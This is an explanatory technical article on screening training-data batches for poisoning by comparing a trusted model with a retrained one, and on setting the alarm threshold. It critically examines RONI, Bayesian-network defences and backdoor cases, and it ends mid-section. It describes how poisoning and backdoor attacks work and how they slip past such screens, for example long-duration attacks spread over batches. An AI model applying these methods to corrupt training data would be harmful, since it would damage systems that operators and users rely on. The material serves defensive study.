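# Screening incoming data batches for poisoning by comparison with a trusted model, and how to set the alarm threshold

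## What problem does batch screening solve?

Batch screening is a defence for machine-learning systems that keep learning from data nobody has vetted. Before such a system accepts a new batch of training data, its operator trains one model without the batch and another with it, then measures how much the two differ. A large difference may mean that someone has tampered with the data, so the operator sets the batch aside for examination. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the threshold that separates a large difference from an ordinary one.

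### Data poisoning and its three aims

This kind of tampering is called data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), gives the current official definitions. In a poisoning attack, an adversary interferes with a model during training. In data poisoning, the adversary does this by controlling part of the training data. The attacker may insert new cases or alter existing ones, with or without control over their labels. Changing the model's parameters directly is called model poisoning, and data screening cannot stop it. Researchers developed the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

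Some attackers poison training data to make a model so poor that people stop using it, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated it on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how strongly it indicates spam. Their attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as evidence of spam. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) reports that a filter trained on about 1,000 clean messages labelled 97% of legitimate mail correctly, but only 4.6% when the strongest version of the attack made up 1% of the training inbox.

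Other attackers want the model to give a wrong answer on a chosen target and prefer that it work normally elsewhere. On the same filter, an attacker who expects a particular email, such as a competitor's bid, can guess some of its words and plant them in spam. When the attacker guessed half the words correctly, again at 1% contamination, the filter classified only 5.8% of the targeted messages as legitimate.

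The remaining aim is a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. In the first published example, from 2017, the designers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the input to the finished model.

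These aims matter for screening because some leave much larger traces than others. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy, while it calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It also reports that, without some further assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Any score that measures how much a model has changed overall is therefore better suited to detecting general damage than targeted or backdoor attacks.

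### Why systems that retrain are exposed

Conventional computer security keeps outsiders away from the system, but Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that people who build training sets often let outsiders contribute, by collecting anonymous material from the web or accepting submissions directly. An attacker has one opportunity to poison a system that trains once on such data, but if the system retrains every week, the attacker gets a new opportunity each week and can study the current model first.

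Spam filters retrain because spam changes, and Barreno and colleagues give a toy example of how a spammer could exploit that retraining. The spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses single words and ignores their order cannot tell the two apart. If it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the sales pitch through. The spammer's main practical problem is timing, because the filter has to retrain on the harmless message before the campaign begins.

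NIST describes attacks of this kind as difficult to mount and lists only a few documented cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from conversations with users, who corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam classifier. In a third case, someone submitted many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and antivirus verdicts on them. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that some of the copies would not run but were still labeled as the same ransomware family. In all three cases, the attackers acted after the model's release and counted on it being updated. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that the most common poisoning his team at Google observed was model skewing,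 in which attackers try to shift the line between what a classifier treats as good and bad.

Malware detectors are also vulnerable because they often learn from labels produced by others. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed that an attacker can embed tiny malicious-looking patterns in harmless Android programs so that antivirus engines label the programs as malware, which poisons any detector trained on those crowd-sourced labels. Routine retraining can also expose a detector to poisoning. Operators of industrial plants retrain their attack detectors because sensor readings shift over the years, and an attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to ignore the real attack later.

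Large language models take in outside data at several stages. NIST lists the web text used in initial training, the example answers used for instruction tuning, and people's ratings of a model's output. An attacker can buy an expired web domain that a published dataset still points to and replace its content. Data poisoning also attracts some popular interest. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit community on the subject, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. The article's opening example of success, a false report of Donald Trump's death in an AI search summary, is weak evidence of poisoning because a search summary can repeat a false web page without the model having been trained on it.

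### The screening loop

Batch screening checks data from the outside source before it enters the training set. The trusted set $T$ contains the $N$ cases already validated, and the incoming batch $B$ contains $n$ new cases. The loop runs as follows.

1. Learn the trusted model $M_0$ from $T$ alone.
2. Receive the incoming batch $B$ and keep it apart from $T$.
3. Learn the combined model $M_1$ from $T$ and $B$ together, with the same algorithm and settings.
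4. Compute the discrepancy score $s$, a number that expresses how far $M_1$ differs from $M_0$.
5. Compare $s$ with the alarm threshold $\tau$.
6. If $s \le \tau$, accept the batch: $B$ joins the trusted set and $M_1$ becomes the new trusted model. If $s > \tau$, keep $M_0$ in service and hold $B$ for offline review, in which people or slower tools examine it before anyone accepts or discards it.

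Some scores skip step 3 and measure instead how badly the batch fits $M_0$. The rest of the loop stays the same.

Barreno and colleagues had already applied the before-and-after comparison to single emails in a defence called RONI. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* (Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues, 2019) applied it to whole batches, comparing diagrams of which variables depend on which. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of it to neural networks that learn a sequence of tasks without storing old data. The system saves the network's weights before each new task, trains, tests for poison, and restores the saved weights if the test is positive. Because there is no stored trusted set to retrain on, the "combined model" here is the old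 network after further training on the new data.

Experiments by Pawlak and colleagues also show why it helps to screen a batch before accepting it. Their attacker is weak, with access to one task but not to the model, and uses standard image corruptions such as blur. When they mixed the corrupted classes with the others in a single training run, performance on the other classes did not suffer. But training on the same corrupted data as one step in a sequence damaged both what the network had already learned and what it learned afterwards.

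The loop rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the initial trusted set is clean. If that set already contains poison, $M_0$ is an unreliable baseline, and a clean batch that corrects the model may well look like an attack. Trust in the initial set therefore has to be based on something else, such as hand checking or a known origin.

The loop also assumes that the attacker controls only part of the later data. Barreno and colleagues remark that if an attacker has arbitrary control over all the training data, it is hard to see how a learner can learn anything useful. This limit applies to the stream as a whole, so a single batch may still be entirely poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues consider this realistic when one supplier provides a small task.

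Finally, someone must be able to review the batches the test holds back. If nobody does, those batches, including the clean ones, are either never used or added to the training set anyway once the backlog grows too large.

### Filtering single cases and tolerating bad data

Batch screening is related to two established approaches. NIST groups many defences under data sanitization, which finds and removes poisoned cases before training, and robust training, which changes the learning algorithm so that bad cases do less harm.

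*SAGE* (2026) sanitizes image data by comparing each suspect image with reference images whose label and status, clean or poisoned, have been verified. It removes the suspect when the estimate of its poison status reaches 0.5. A filter of this kind can discard eleven bad images from a batch of a thousand and keep the other 989, whereas a batch test holds all thousand. But many filters that judge cases one at a time look for unusual cases, which assumes that most cases are normal. Pawlak and colleagues argue that most standard defences fail in continual learning for this reason, since in a fully poisoned batch the poisoned cases are the majority. Comparison with a trusted model does not require most of the batch to be normal, and it can also detect the joint effect of many cases that each look harmless.

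Robust training reduces the influence of poisoned data without identifying which examples are poisoned. The learner can ignore the examples with the largest errors when fitting the model, or train several models on separate portions of the data and have them vote, so that poison in one portion affects only one vote. Statisticians measure the strength of such procedures by their breakdown point, the level of contamination an attacker needs to move the result arbitrarily far. Below that level the damage is limited, but the poison stays in the dataset and nobody learns that an attack took place. Operators can use these methods together with screening, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, recommends combining anomaly detection, robust optimization and filtering by how trustworthy the data is.

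### Four outcomes, and why clean batches move the model

A batch is either clean or poisoned, and the test either accepts it or holds it.

| | Accepted ($s \le \tau$) | Held for review ($s > \tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean batch** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Poisoned batch** | Missed batch | Detection |

A false alarm takes up reviewers' time and delays clean data, which may be the new data the model most needs. A missed poisoned batch does more than immediate damage, because in step 6 it joins the trusted set and becomes part of the standard for judging the next batch. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more poisoned batches through.

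There would be no trade-off if clean batches left the model exactly as it was. They rarely do, because every batch is a finite sample and no two samples are alike. The simplest possible model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the "model" is just the average of one measurement, and that the score is the distance between the old average and the new one. If $\bar{x}_T$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the averages of the trusted set and the batch, adding the batch shifts the model by

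$$\frac{n}{N+n}\,(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_T).$$

When all cases come independently from the same honest source, with standard deviation $\sigma$, this shift is zero on average, but its own standard deviation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{N(N+n)}}.$$

With 10,000 trusted cases and a clean batch of 500, chance typically shifts the average by about $0.0022\sigma$. If an attacker replaces 25 of the 500 cases with values $3\sigma$ above the true average, the expected shift is about $0.0071\sigma$, more than three times the typical chance shift, and a sensible threshold has a fair chance of catching it. If the attacker replaces only five cases, the expected shift is about $0.0014\sigma$, which is smaller than the typical chance shift. No threshold on this score can reliably catch the second attack without also holding many clean batches.

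Random choices in training are another source of movement in neural networks, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. Pawlak and colleagues allow for this by training on one task that they assume to be clean, repeating the run with several random seeds, and measuring how much the network's internal activity changes each time. They set the threshold at a high value from those runs, such as the 90th percentile or the maximum. This is a weak basis for a threshold, because repeated runs on a single task measure the randomness of training and give little information about how clean tasks differ from one another.

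The clean distribution is the spread of discrepancy scores that clean batches produce by chance, for a given trusted set, batch size and learning algorithm. The probability of a false alarm is the share of this distribution that lies above the alarm threshold $\tau$. A defender can estimate the distribution by running batches of known origin through the screening loop and recording their scores. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarize text, similarly flags a model whose score exceeds a threshold calibrated on clean data.

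The defender can't calculate the probability of missing a poisoned batch in a similar way, because it depends on how poisoned batches score, and the attacker chooses the poison, possibly with the threshold in mind. Defenders therefore usually start from the distribution of clean scores, the only one they can measure in advance, when setting a threshold. Alsuwat and colleagues applied a blunter rule to their Bayesian networks, treating any change in the learned model as potentially malicious, which amounts to a threshold of zero.

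## How does screening with two Bayesian networks work, and what did its tests show?

Alsuwat and colleagues could set their threshold at zero because they screen Bayesian networks. Each arrow in a network's diagram is either present or absent, and many clean batches change no arrows. Layer 1 of their two-layer method compares the diagrams learned with and without the batch, and layer 2 checks each new case against the trusted model.

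### Bayesian networks and the PC algorithm

A Bayesian network describes how a set of variables depend on one another. It has a graph, with one node per variable and arrows that never form a loop, and a table for each node. The table gives the probability of the node's values for every combination of values of its parents, which are the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the table entries gives the probability of a complete case:

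$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i).$$

Both studies in this section use the Chest Clinic network, a small fictitious example that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988. It has eight yes/no variables and eight arrows. A visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking makes lung cancer and bronchitis more likely. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both point to a node that records whether the patient has either disease. That node points to an abnormal X-ray and breathlessness, and bronchitis also points to breathlessness.

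The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, learns such a graph from data. It tests pairs of variables for independence, first directly and then with other variables held fixed, and keeps a link only if the pair is dependent in every test. Next it looks for v-structures, in which two unlinked nodes both point to a third, as tuberculosis and lung cancer do to the "either disease" node. It can recognise them because the two causes are independent until something is known about their common effect. The algorithm then works out any other link directions that follow from the v-structures.

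PC can't determine the direction of some links. For example, "smoking causes bronchitis" and "bronchitis causes smoking" fit a table of smokers and bronchitis patients equally well. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. Equivalent graphs imply the same independences, so observational data can't distinguish them. PC therefore identifies a class of equivalent graphs, and some implementations pick one by choosing the remaining directions at random.

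PC is also sensitive to errors in its independence tests when data are limited, according to *CauTion* (2026), a paper on combining several causal discovery methods. The paper adds that errors about which variables are linked carry over into the directions of the arrows. One borderline test can therefore alter several arrows.

### Layer 1: any change in the graph

Layer 1 extends RONI, a defence that screens single emails, to whole batches. It compares the graphs of the trusted model $M_0$ and the combined model $M_1$ by assigning a penalty to every pair of nodes. The sum of these penalties is the structural distance $ds(M_0,M_1)$.

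| Difference between the two graphs | Cost |
|---|---|
| No link in either graph, or the same arrow in both | 0 |
| Arrow reversed, no v-structure affected | 2 |
| Link added or removed, no v-structure affected | 4 |
| Link added, removed or reversed, v-structure affected | 8 |

The rule treats a v-structure as affected if more than one arrow enters the node at the arrow's head, or at its new head if the arrow has been reversed.

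Layer 1 sends the whole batch to offline review if $ds>0$, so the weights don't affect the decision. A single reversed arrow triggers the same alarm as a completely different graph. The weights would matter only if the defender set a higher threshold or used the score to decide which batch to review first.

The cost of 2 is also hard to justify. Alsuwat and colleagues say such a reversal changes the Markov equivalence class, but by the standard definition it does not, because the links and v-structures stay the same. If the software picks a random direction for links whose direction the data don't determine, this kind of reversal can raise an alarm when the data contain nothing new. Comparing equivalence classes instead of individual arrows would remove the problem.

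The method can also miss attacks, because the distance compares only the networks' graphs and not their probability tables. An attacker can make lung cancer look much less common among smokers without raising the score, as long as the link between smoking and lung cancer stays in the graph.

### Layer 2: cases that conflict with the trusted model

For each case in the batch, layer 2 computes a conflict measure from the trusted model:

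$$\mathrm{conf}(v_1,\dots,v_k)=\log_2\frac{P(v_1)\,P(v_2)\cdots P(v_k)}{P(v_1,\dots,v_k)}.$$

The numerator is the probability the case would have if all its variables were unrelated, and the denominator is its probability under the trusted model. A positive value means that the combination is less likely under the model than it would be if the variables were unrelated. Layer 2 sends every case with a positive value to offline review, along with any case that has zero probability under the model. The rest of the batch joins the trusted set, whereas layer 1 holds back the whole batch.

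The measure came from medicine and was nearly thirty years old by then. In *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990) wanted a diagnostic program to warn its user when a patient's findings did not fit together. They tried the measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders, using what were supposed to be normal findings. The conflict score was 23.3. They traced the conflict through the network and went back to the expert who had supplied the findings, who recognised that he had written 200 microvolts instead of 540. Correcting the value lowered the score to −1.5.

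This result supports the measure, though 23.3 is far above zero. Jensen and colleagues called a positive value a sign of *possible* conflict and wrote that the significance of specific positive values still needed work. They also noted that a rare but genuine case can score high. In their example, a burglar alarm goes off while a seismometer in the same house registers nothing, which gives a conflict score of 4.5. A flood would account for both facts. They therefore look for a hypothesis $H$ that the findings make much more probable, and regard the conflict as explained if $\log_2 [P(H\mid\text{findings})/P(H)]$ exceeds the conflict score. The value for the flood is 5.6, which is above 4.5, so the flood explains the conflict. Layer 2 has no such step, so the offline reviewers must look for explanations themselves.

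### The Chest Clinic experiments

Alsuwat and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the trusted set, and can add bad cases equal to at most 5% of that set. They generated 20,000 cases from the Chest Clinic network, ran the PC algorithm on them at a significance level of 0.05, and then poisoned the data by hand. To create a false link between two variables, they tabulated the cases by the values of both and added cases to the cell that contributed most to the test statistic. To destroy a link, they moved cases from that cell to the one that contributed least.

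Every attack succeeded, with very few cases.

| Change to the learned graph | Bad cases needed |
|---|---|
| Add a link between breathlessness and smoking | 67 |
| Add a link between smoking and "either disease" | 21 |
| Add a link between Asia and "either disease" | 7 |
| Link tuberculosis to lung cancer, which breaks their v-structure | 4 |
| Remove the link between Asia and tuberculosis | 3 |
| Add a link between bronchitis and lung cancer | 7 |

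The largest of these attacks used 0.34% of the data, far below the 5% allowance. The number of cases an attack must add depends heavily on which kind it adds. In the group's earlier trials on 10,000 cases, linking breathlessness to smoking took either 74 extra smokers with breathlessness or 1,701 extra non-smokers without it.

Layer 1 caught all of these one-step attacks. This was almost guaranteed, because the experimenters counted an attack as successful when the graph changed, and the same change raises the alarm.

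The paper's more original contribution is the long-duration attack, which it defines for the first time in this setting. The attacker spreads the bad cases over batches $1,\dots,w$. If batch $i$ has $n_i$ cases and a share $\lambda_i$ of them is bad, the attacker must keep the total within the same allowance:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{w}\lambda_i n_i<0.05\,N.$$

For these tests the researchers used 12,000 cases as the trusted set and divided the other 8,000 into four batches. The attacks needed the same number of bad cases as before, but the early batches left the graph unchanged, so Layer 1 accepted them and their bad cases became trusted data.

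In three of the attacks, the graph changed only after the fourth batch, which contained no poison. One attack linked Asia to "either disease", another linked tuberculosis to lung cancer, and the third removed the link between Asia and tuberculosis. Presumably the earlier poison had left a test result close to its cutoff, and ordinary variation among the 2,000 clean cases pushed it over. An alarm at that point would send reviewers to a clean batch, and discarding it would leave all the poison in place.

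Layer 2 is meant to deal with this by examining every case as it arrives, whether or not the graph has changed. Alsuwat and colleagues report that it found conflicting cases in the long-duration attacks, and mention more than 200 experiments of this type. The strength of this evidence depends on how many conflicting cases layer 2 finds when there is no attack.

### How clean data fare against a threshold of zero

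The Chest Clinic network is small enough to work this out. Under its standard probabilities, 1% of patients have visited Asia, 98.96% do not have tuberculosis, and 0.95% have visited Asia and do not have it. On those two variables alone, a healthy visitor scores

$$\log_2\frac{0.01\times 0.9896}{0.0095}\approx 0.06.$$

This is above zero, even though 95% of visitors to Asia do not have tuberculosis. The model gives them a slightly higher probability of having it than other people, so not having it counts as a slight conflict.

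Layer 2 uses all eight variables, and the other six can outweigh a conflict this small or create a larger one. A smoker with bronchitis who is not breathless, has a normal X-ray and has never been to Asia scores about 0.96, and roughly one patient in twenty fits that description. All the combinations with a positive score have a total probability of about 15%, so layer 2 would send about 300 of the 2,000 patients in a clean batch to offline review. Most of those 300 would have bronchitis without breathlessness, or breathlessness without bronchitis.

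Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, constructed a two-variable model in which the proportion is even higher, with a case drawn from the model itself having a 55% chance of scoring above zero. Zero is therefore a poor threshold for individual cases. She also showed that the *average* score of cases drawn from the model is never positive, which makes zero a sensible threshold for averages.

Finding conflicting cases in a poisoned batch is weak evidence of detection if a clean batch also contains hundreds of them. The largest long-duration attack spread 67 bad cases over four batches, or about 17 in each. Even if layer 2 had flagged all of them, they would have been only about 5% of the cases awaiting review. For the smaller attacks, the proportion is well under 1%.

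Some of the poison would not be flagged at all. Take the attack that links tuberculosis to lung cancer with four cases. In a two-by-two table the cell with the smallest expected count always contributes most to the test statistic, and here that cell holds the patients with both diseases. Under the standard probabilities, a patient with both diseases and an abnormal X-ray scores below zero whatever the other answers are. If the patient also smokes, has bronchitis, is breathless and has never visited Asia, the score is about −9.4. Patients like this are rare, but their symptoms fit their diseases perfectly, and the conflict measure rewards a good fit. (The graph that PC learned differed somewhat from the true one, so scores from the learned model would differ somewhat too.)

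An attacker can poison data without adding odd cases. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes attacks that steer a Bayesian model's conclusions by deleting some true observations and duplicating others. The attacks target the model's probabilities rather than its graph, and deletion requires access to the stored data. But anyone who supplies a batch can duplicate genuine cases within it, and a duplicate gets the same conflict score as the original.

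A higher threshold would limit layer 2's false alarms, but it would also greatly narrow what the layer can detect. For cases drawn from the trusted model, the average of $2^{\mathrm{conf}}$ is at most 1, so the probability of a score of $c$ or more is at most $2^{-c}$. To keep the chance of flagging anyone in a clean batch of 2,000 below 5%, this bound gives a threshold of about 15.3. In the Chest Clinic network, no possible patient scores above about 7.1. Layer 2 would therefore flag only cases with zero probability under the model, such as a patient with tuberculosis recorded as having neither disease. That check is useful, but it won't stop an attacker whose false records are consistent.

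A threshold of zero is easier to justify for Layer 1, since a clean batch often doesn't change the graph. Suppose an independence test at the 0.05 level is run on two unrelated variables, first with 12,000 trusted cases and then with 2,000 clean ones added. Under the usual normal approximation, the two results differ about 3.5% of the time. PC runs many tests on eight variables, but multiplying 3.5% by the number of pairs would overstate the risk, because later tests can remove a link that an earlier one wrongly kept. Still, a clean batch completed three of the attacks, so 2,000 clean cases can change the graph when a test is near its cutoff.

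Removing the link between visiting Asia and tuberculosis took three altered cases, which is about the size of ordinary chance variation. A random sample of 20,000 patients would be expected to include ten people who had visited Asia and had tuberculosis, and that number typically varies by about three in either direction.

The "validated" graph used as the trusted model was not Markov equivalent to the true Chest Clinic network, even though PC learned it from 20,000 clean cases. In the true network, bronchitis and "either disease" both point to breathlessness, but in the learned graph the arrow runs from breathlessness to bronchitis, so that v-structure is missing. If further clean data allowed PC to find it, the graph would become more accurate, but $ds$ would rise above zero and layer 1 would hold back the batch that improved it.

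This does happen as data accumulate. *CasualSynth* (2026), which tests ways of generating artificial data, ran PC on ALARM, a larger benchmark network. The number of spurious and missing edges fell from 12 with 1,000 cases to 9 with 10,000. A defender who had screened the extra 9,000 clean cases in batches would have had at least one alarm, and each correction would have looked like an attack. Alsuwat and colleagues say they are still working on how to tell a real shift in the data from an initial model that never represented the data well. They give no false-alarm rate for either layer.

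### The 2024 version: an alarm when certainty falls

Two of the original researchers returned to the problem with a new score. Alzahrani, Alsuwat and Alsuwat (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Latent Variables in Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks*, keep the comparison between a trusted and a combined model, and add a hidden variable between two chosen nodes to express how strongly the data support each pair of values. (Readers who consult both papers should know that they swap the labels. $B_1$ is the trusted network in 2019 and the combined one in 2024.)

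The score comes from a beta distribution, which describes what one knows about an unknown proportion after counting. If $k$ of $n$ cases show a given pair of values, say a visit to Asia together with tuberculosis, the distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\;n-k+1)$. Its density peaks at $k/n$, and the height of the peak is approximately

$$\psi\approx\frac{n}{\sqrt{2\pi k\,(1-k/n)}}.$$

More data usually make the estimate more certain, so the curve narrows and its peak rises. Alzahrani and colleagues treat a rise in the peak as a sign of a clean batch and any drop as a sign of poisoning.

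The tests used 15 batches of 2,000 cases generated from the Chest Clinic network and tracked the peaks of the Beta densities under four kinds of attack. Each attack produced two alarms. For Asia and tuberculosis, the alarms came at batches 3 and 8. The paper reports a peak of 964 for $\mathrm{Beta}(7,5995)$ at batch 3 and 1,541 for $\mathrm{Beta}(18,15984)$ at batch 8, and recomputing the exact densities gives the same figures. These distributions correspond to 6 patients with this pair of values among 6,000 and 17 among 16,000, so the published score depends only on how often the pair occurs.

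That makes it possible to see what triggers the alarm. Suppose that $t$ batches of equal size have contained $k$ cases of an uncommon pair. By the formula above, the next batch lowers the peak if it contains more than

$$\frac{k}{t}\left(2+\frac{1}{t}\right)$$

of them. Put simply, the alarm goes off when a batch contains a little over twice the usual number.

For rare pairs, chance alone regularly lowers the peak. After two batches, the data contained 2 visitors with tuberculosis among 4,000 cases. A clean batch should therefore contain 1 on average, and 3 or more are enough to lower the peak. Under the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare events, about 8% of clean batches would contain that many. The third batch contained 4, a count that about 2% of clean batches would match or exceed. Batch 8 is more convincing evidence of poisoning because it contained 6, and fewer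 than one clean batch in a thousand would have so many.

The test for tuberculosis and lung cancer is even more fragile. The published peaks imply that the first three batches contained just one patient with both diseases. One more such patient in batch 4 would have caused a drop, and under the standard probabilities about 68% of clean batches contain at least one. The peaks also imply only one such patient in total across the 13 batches that raised no alarm, instead of the expected 15 or so. The supposedly clean batches therefore can't have been plain random draws from the standard network, and the shortage of patients with both diseases made false alarms less likely than they would be in practice.

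With more common pairs, the rule errs in the opposite direction and can miss poisoning. The alarm at batch 6 concerned patients who have lung cancer but not bronchitis. Judging from the peaks, the batch contained about 154 of them, compared with about 47 in a clean batch. Any reasonable test would catch an excess that large. But the peak would have kept rising with up to about 108 such patients, so an attacker could have added some 60 without raising the alarm. In 2019, it took only seven bad cases to add a false link between bronchitis and lung cancer.

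The rule also detects change in only one direction. Removing the link between Asia and tuberculosis requires making visitors with tuberculosis rarer. When $k$ is small and falls behind its expected growth, the peak for that pair goes up, so the method classifies the batch as clean. In the experiment that was meant to show that the method detects this attack, both flagged batches had more of these patients than usual, which strengthens the link.

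The experiment also seems not to have rejected the batches it flagged. According to the paper, flagged batches go to offline verification and only clean ones join the trusted set. But at each of the eight alarms, the two parameters of the beta distribution add up to 2,000 times the batch number, plus 2. At batch 8 the sum is 16,002, whereas it would be 14,002 if the flagged batch 3 had been left out. The flagged cases therefore stayed in the counts and became part of the baseline for later batches. The sums also include no cases from an earlier trusted set, so the first batch from the untrusted source apparently served as the starting point.

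Alzahrani and colleagues describe their false-positive rate as low but give no figure. In their conclusion, they leave attacks over longer periods and attacks with very little poison to future work. The 2019 paper had added its second layer for both kinds of attack.

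## What else can be compared, and what does each comparison miss?

Most machine-learning models have no graph with arrows to compare, so the defender needs a different discrepancy score. Of the four main options, three compare the trusted model $M_0$ with the combined model $M_1$, and the fourth measures how well the batch fits $M_0$, as the conflict measure does for Bayesian networks.

| Discrepancy score | What the defender computes | What it costs | What it misses |
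|---|---|---|---|
| Change in error | Extra mistakes $M_1$ makes on trusted cases held out of training | Retraining and a labelled quiz set | Damage to inputs unlike the quiz cases |
| Disagreement | Share of inputs on which $M_0$ and $M_1$ give different answers | Retraining, but no labels | Damage to inputs outside the sample |
| Change in parameters or activations | Distance or angle between the two models' weights, or between their internal responses to the same inputs | Retraining, but no labels | Small changes that matter a great deal for a few inputs |
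| Fit | Average error or improbability of the batch under $M_0$ | One pass over the batch, with no retraining | Poison that looks ordinary case by case |

### Change in error: RONI

RONI stands for Reject On Negative Impact. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), proposed it as a defence against their own attacks on SpamBayes. To judge a candidate email $Q$, the defender draws 20 training messages $T_i$ and 50 validation messages $V_i$ at random from the existing pool. The defender trains one filter on $T_i$ and another on $T_i$ plus $Q$, and counts how many more mistakes the second one makes on $V_i$. The score is the average over five such draws:

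$$\text{impact}(Q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\text{errors}(T_i\cup\{Q\},\,V_i)-\text{errors}(T_i,\,V_i)\big].$$

The test set contained 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack described earlier, which fills spam with ordinary words. Each variant ran 15 times. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those values catches every attack email in this set without a false alarm.

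The training sets are deliberately tiny so that the effect of one email can be measured. An email added to 20 others makes up a twenty-first of the data, but in an inbox of 10,000 its effect would be too small to measure. However, ordinary messages also have a large effect on a filter trained on so few emails. About half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so a loss of 4.4 is more than a sixth of them.

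A true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5% could also produce zero false alarms in 120 messages, and the rate in a larger trial was close to that. Barreno and colleagues used training and quiz sets of 100 messages each and measured the impact of 50 messages from the initial inbox to see what was normal. They rejected any candidate whose impact was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. This version again caught every dictionary email, but it also rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Trained without the rejected messages, the filter recognised slightly less legitimate mail (95% instead of 97%) and more spam (87% instead of 80%). Screening made training about a hundred times slower.

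### Why targeted attacks and backdoors pass

RONI failed in both studies against the focused attack, which targets a single expected email. In the larger trial, it removed only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Even with that 25% removed, only 21% of the targeted messages were classified as legitimate.

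Nelson and colleagues explain that a dictionary email contains words from nearly all legitimate mail, so the damage shows up in any sample of messages, whereas a focused email damages the filter's judgement of one future message, which may have little in common with the validation messages. Detection improved as the attacker guessed more words, probably because more of the planted words also occurred in other mail.

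The same reasoning applies to any score computed on trusted data. Suppose that the poison changes the model's answers only for certain inputs, and that these make up a share $p$ of ordinary inputs. A quiz set of $m$ cases contains none of them with probability

$$(1-p)^m.$$

If poisoning affects one input in 10,000 ($p = 0.0001$), a quiz set of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no affected inputs. If it contains one, the error rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a clean batch could easily cause. If the attack targets a single future email, $p$ is practically zero. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in trusted data, $p$ is exactly zero, and a larger quiz set doesn't help.

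*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) shows how a comparison of accuracy on clean data can miss a backdoor. The paper describes a sketch classifier trained on data held by ten participants, with varying numbers of them planting a backdoor. When all ten were malicious, the trigger worked on 54.7% of test images. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 0.8 percentage points, however many participants were malicious.

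### Telling the test what the target is

A defender who knows which input the attacker is targeting can include that input in the test set. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) tests this idea on targeted poisoning. Its target-aware RONI defence samples small training sets that each produce a model that classifies the target correctly. It then adds the same suspect example to each set, retrains the models, and rejects the example if enough of them misclassify the target. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each defence corrected.

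| Task | RONI | Target-aware RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Android malware | 0% | 15% |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 0% | 40% |
| Predicting data breaches at organisations | Timed out | 20% |
| Classifying images | Not feasible | Not feasible |

For the images, either version would have needed more than 50,000 retrained classifiers for each threshold tried. The 40% also came with a large loss of performance, since the cleaned exploit predictor scored only 67% as well as the unpoisoned one.

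These results are somewhat unfair to RONI. Suciu and colleagues assumed that the defender had no clean held-out data, which the original method requires, and the malware figures cover only the 97 attacks on which RONI finished in time. But a clean quiz set would not have solved the main problem. Each poisoned case had only a small effect, and the target changed class because of all of them together, so a test that adds cases one at a time can miss the attack even when the target is in the quiz set.

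Target-aware RONI also can't be used until someone notices the misclassification. By then the poison is in the training set, so the method is more useful for investigating an attack than for screening a batch.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, also start from a known wrong prediction but get much better results. They first show why removing single cases from a large training set is uninformative. When they randomly discarded up to half of the images in a poisoned training set, the network favoured the wrong answer just as strongly, because so many poisoned images remained that no single one made a difference.

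They therefore train many models on random subsets of different sizes and record how strongly each model favours the wrong answer. For each case $i$, they estimate its average effect across subsets $S$ that do not already contain it:

$$\text{effect}_i=\mathbb{E}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big],$$

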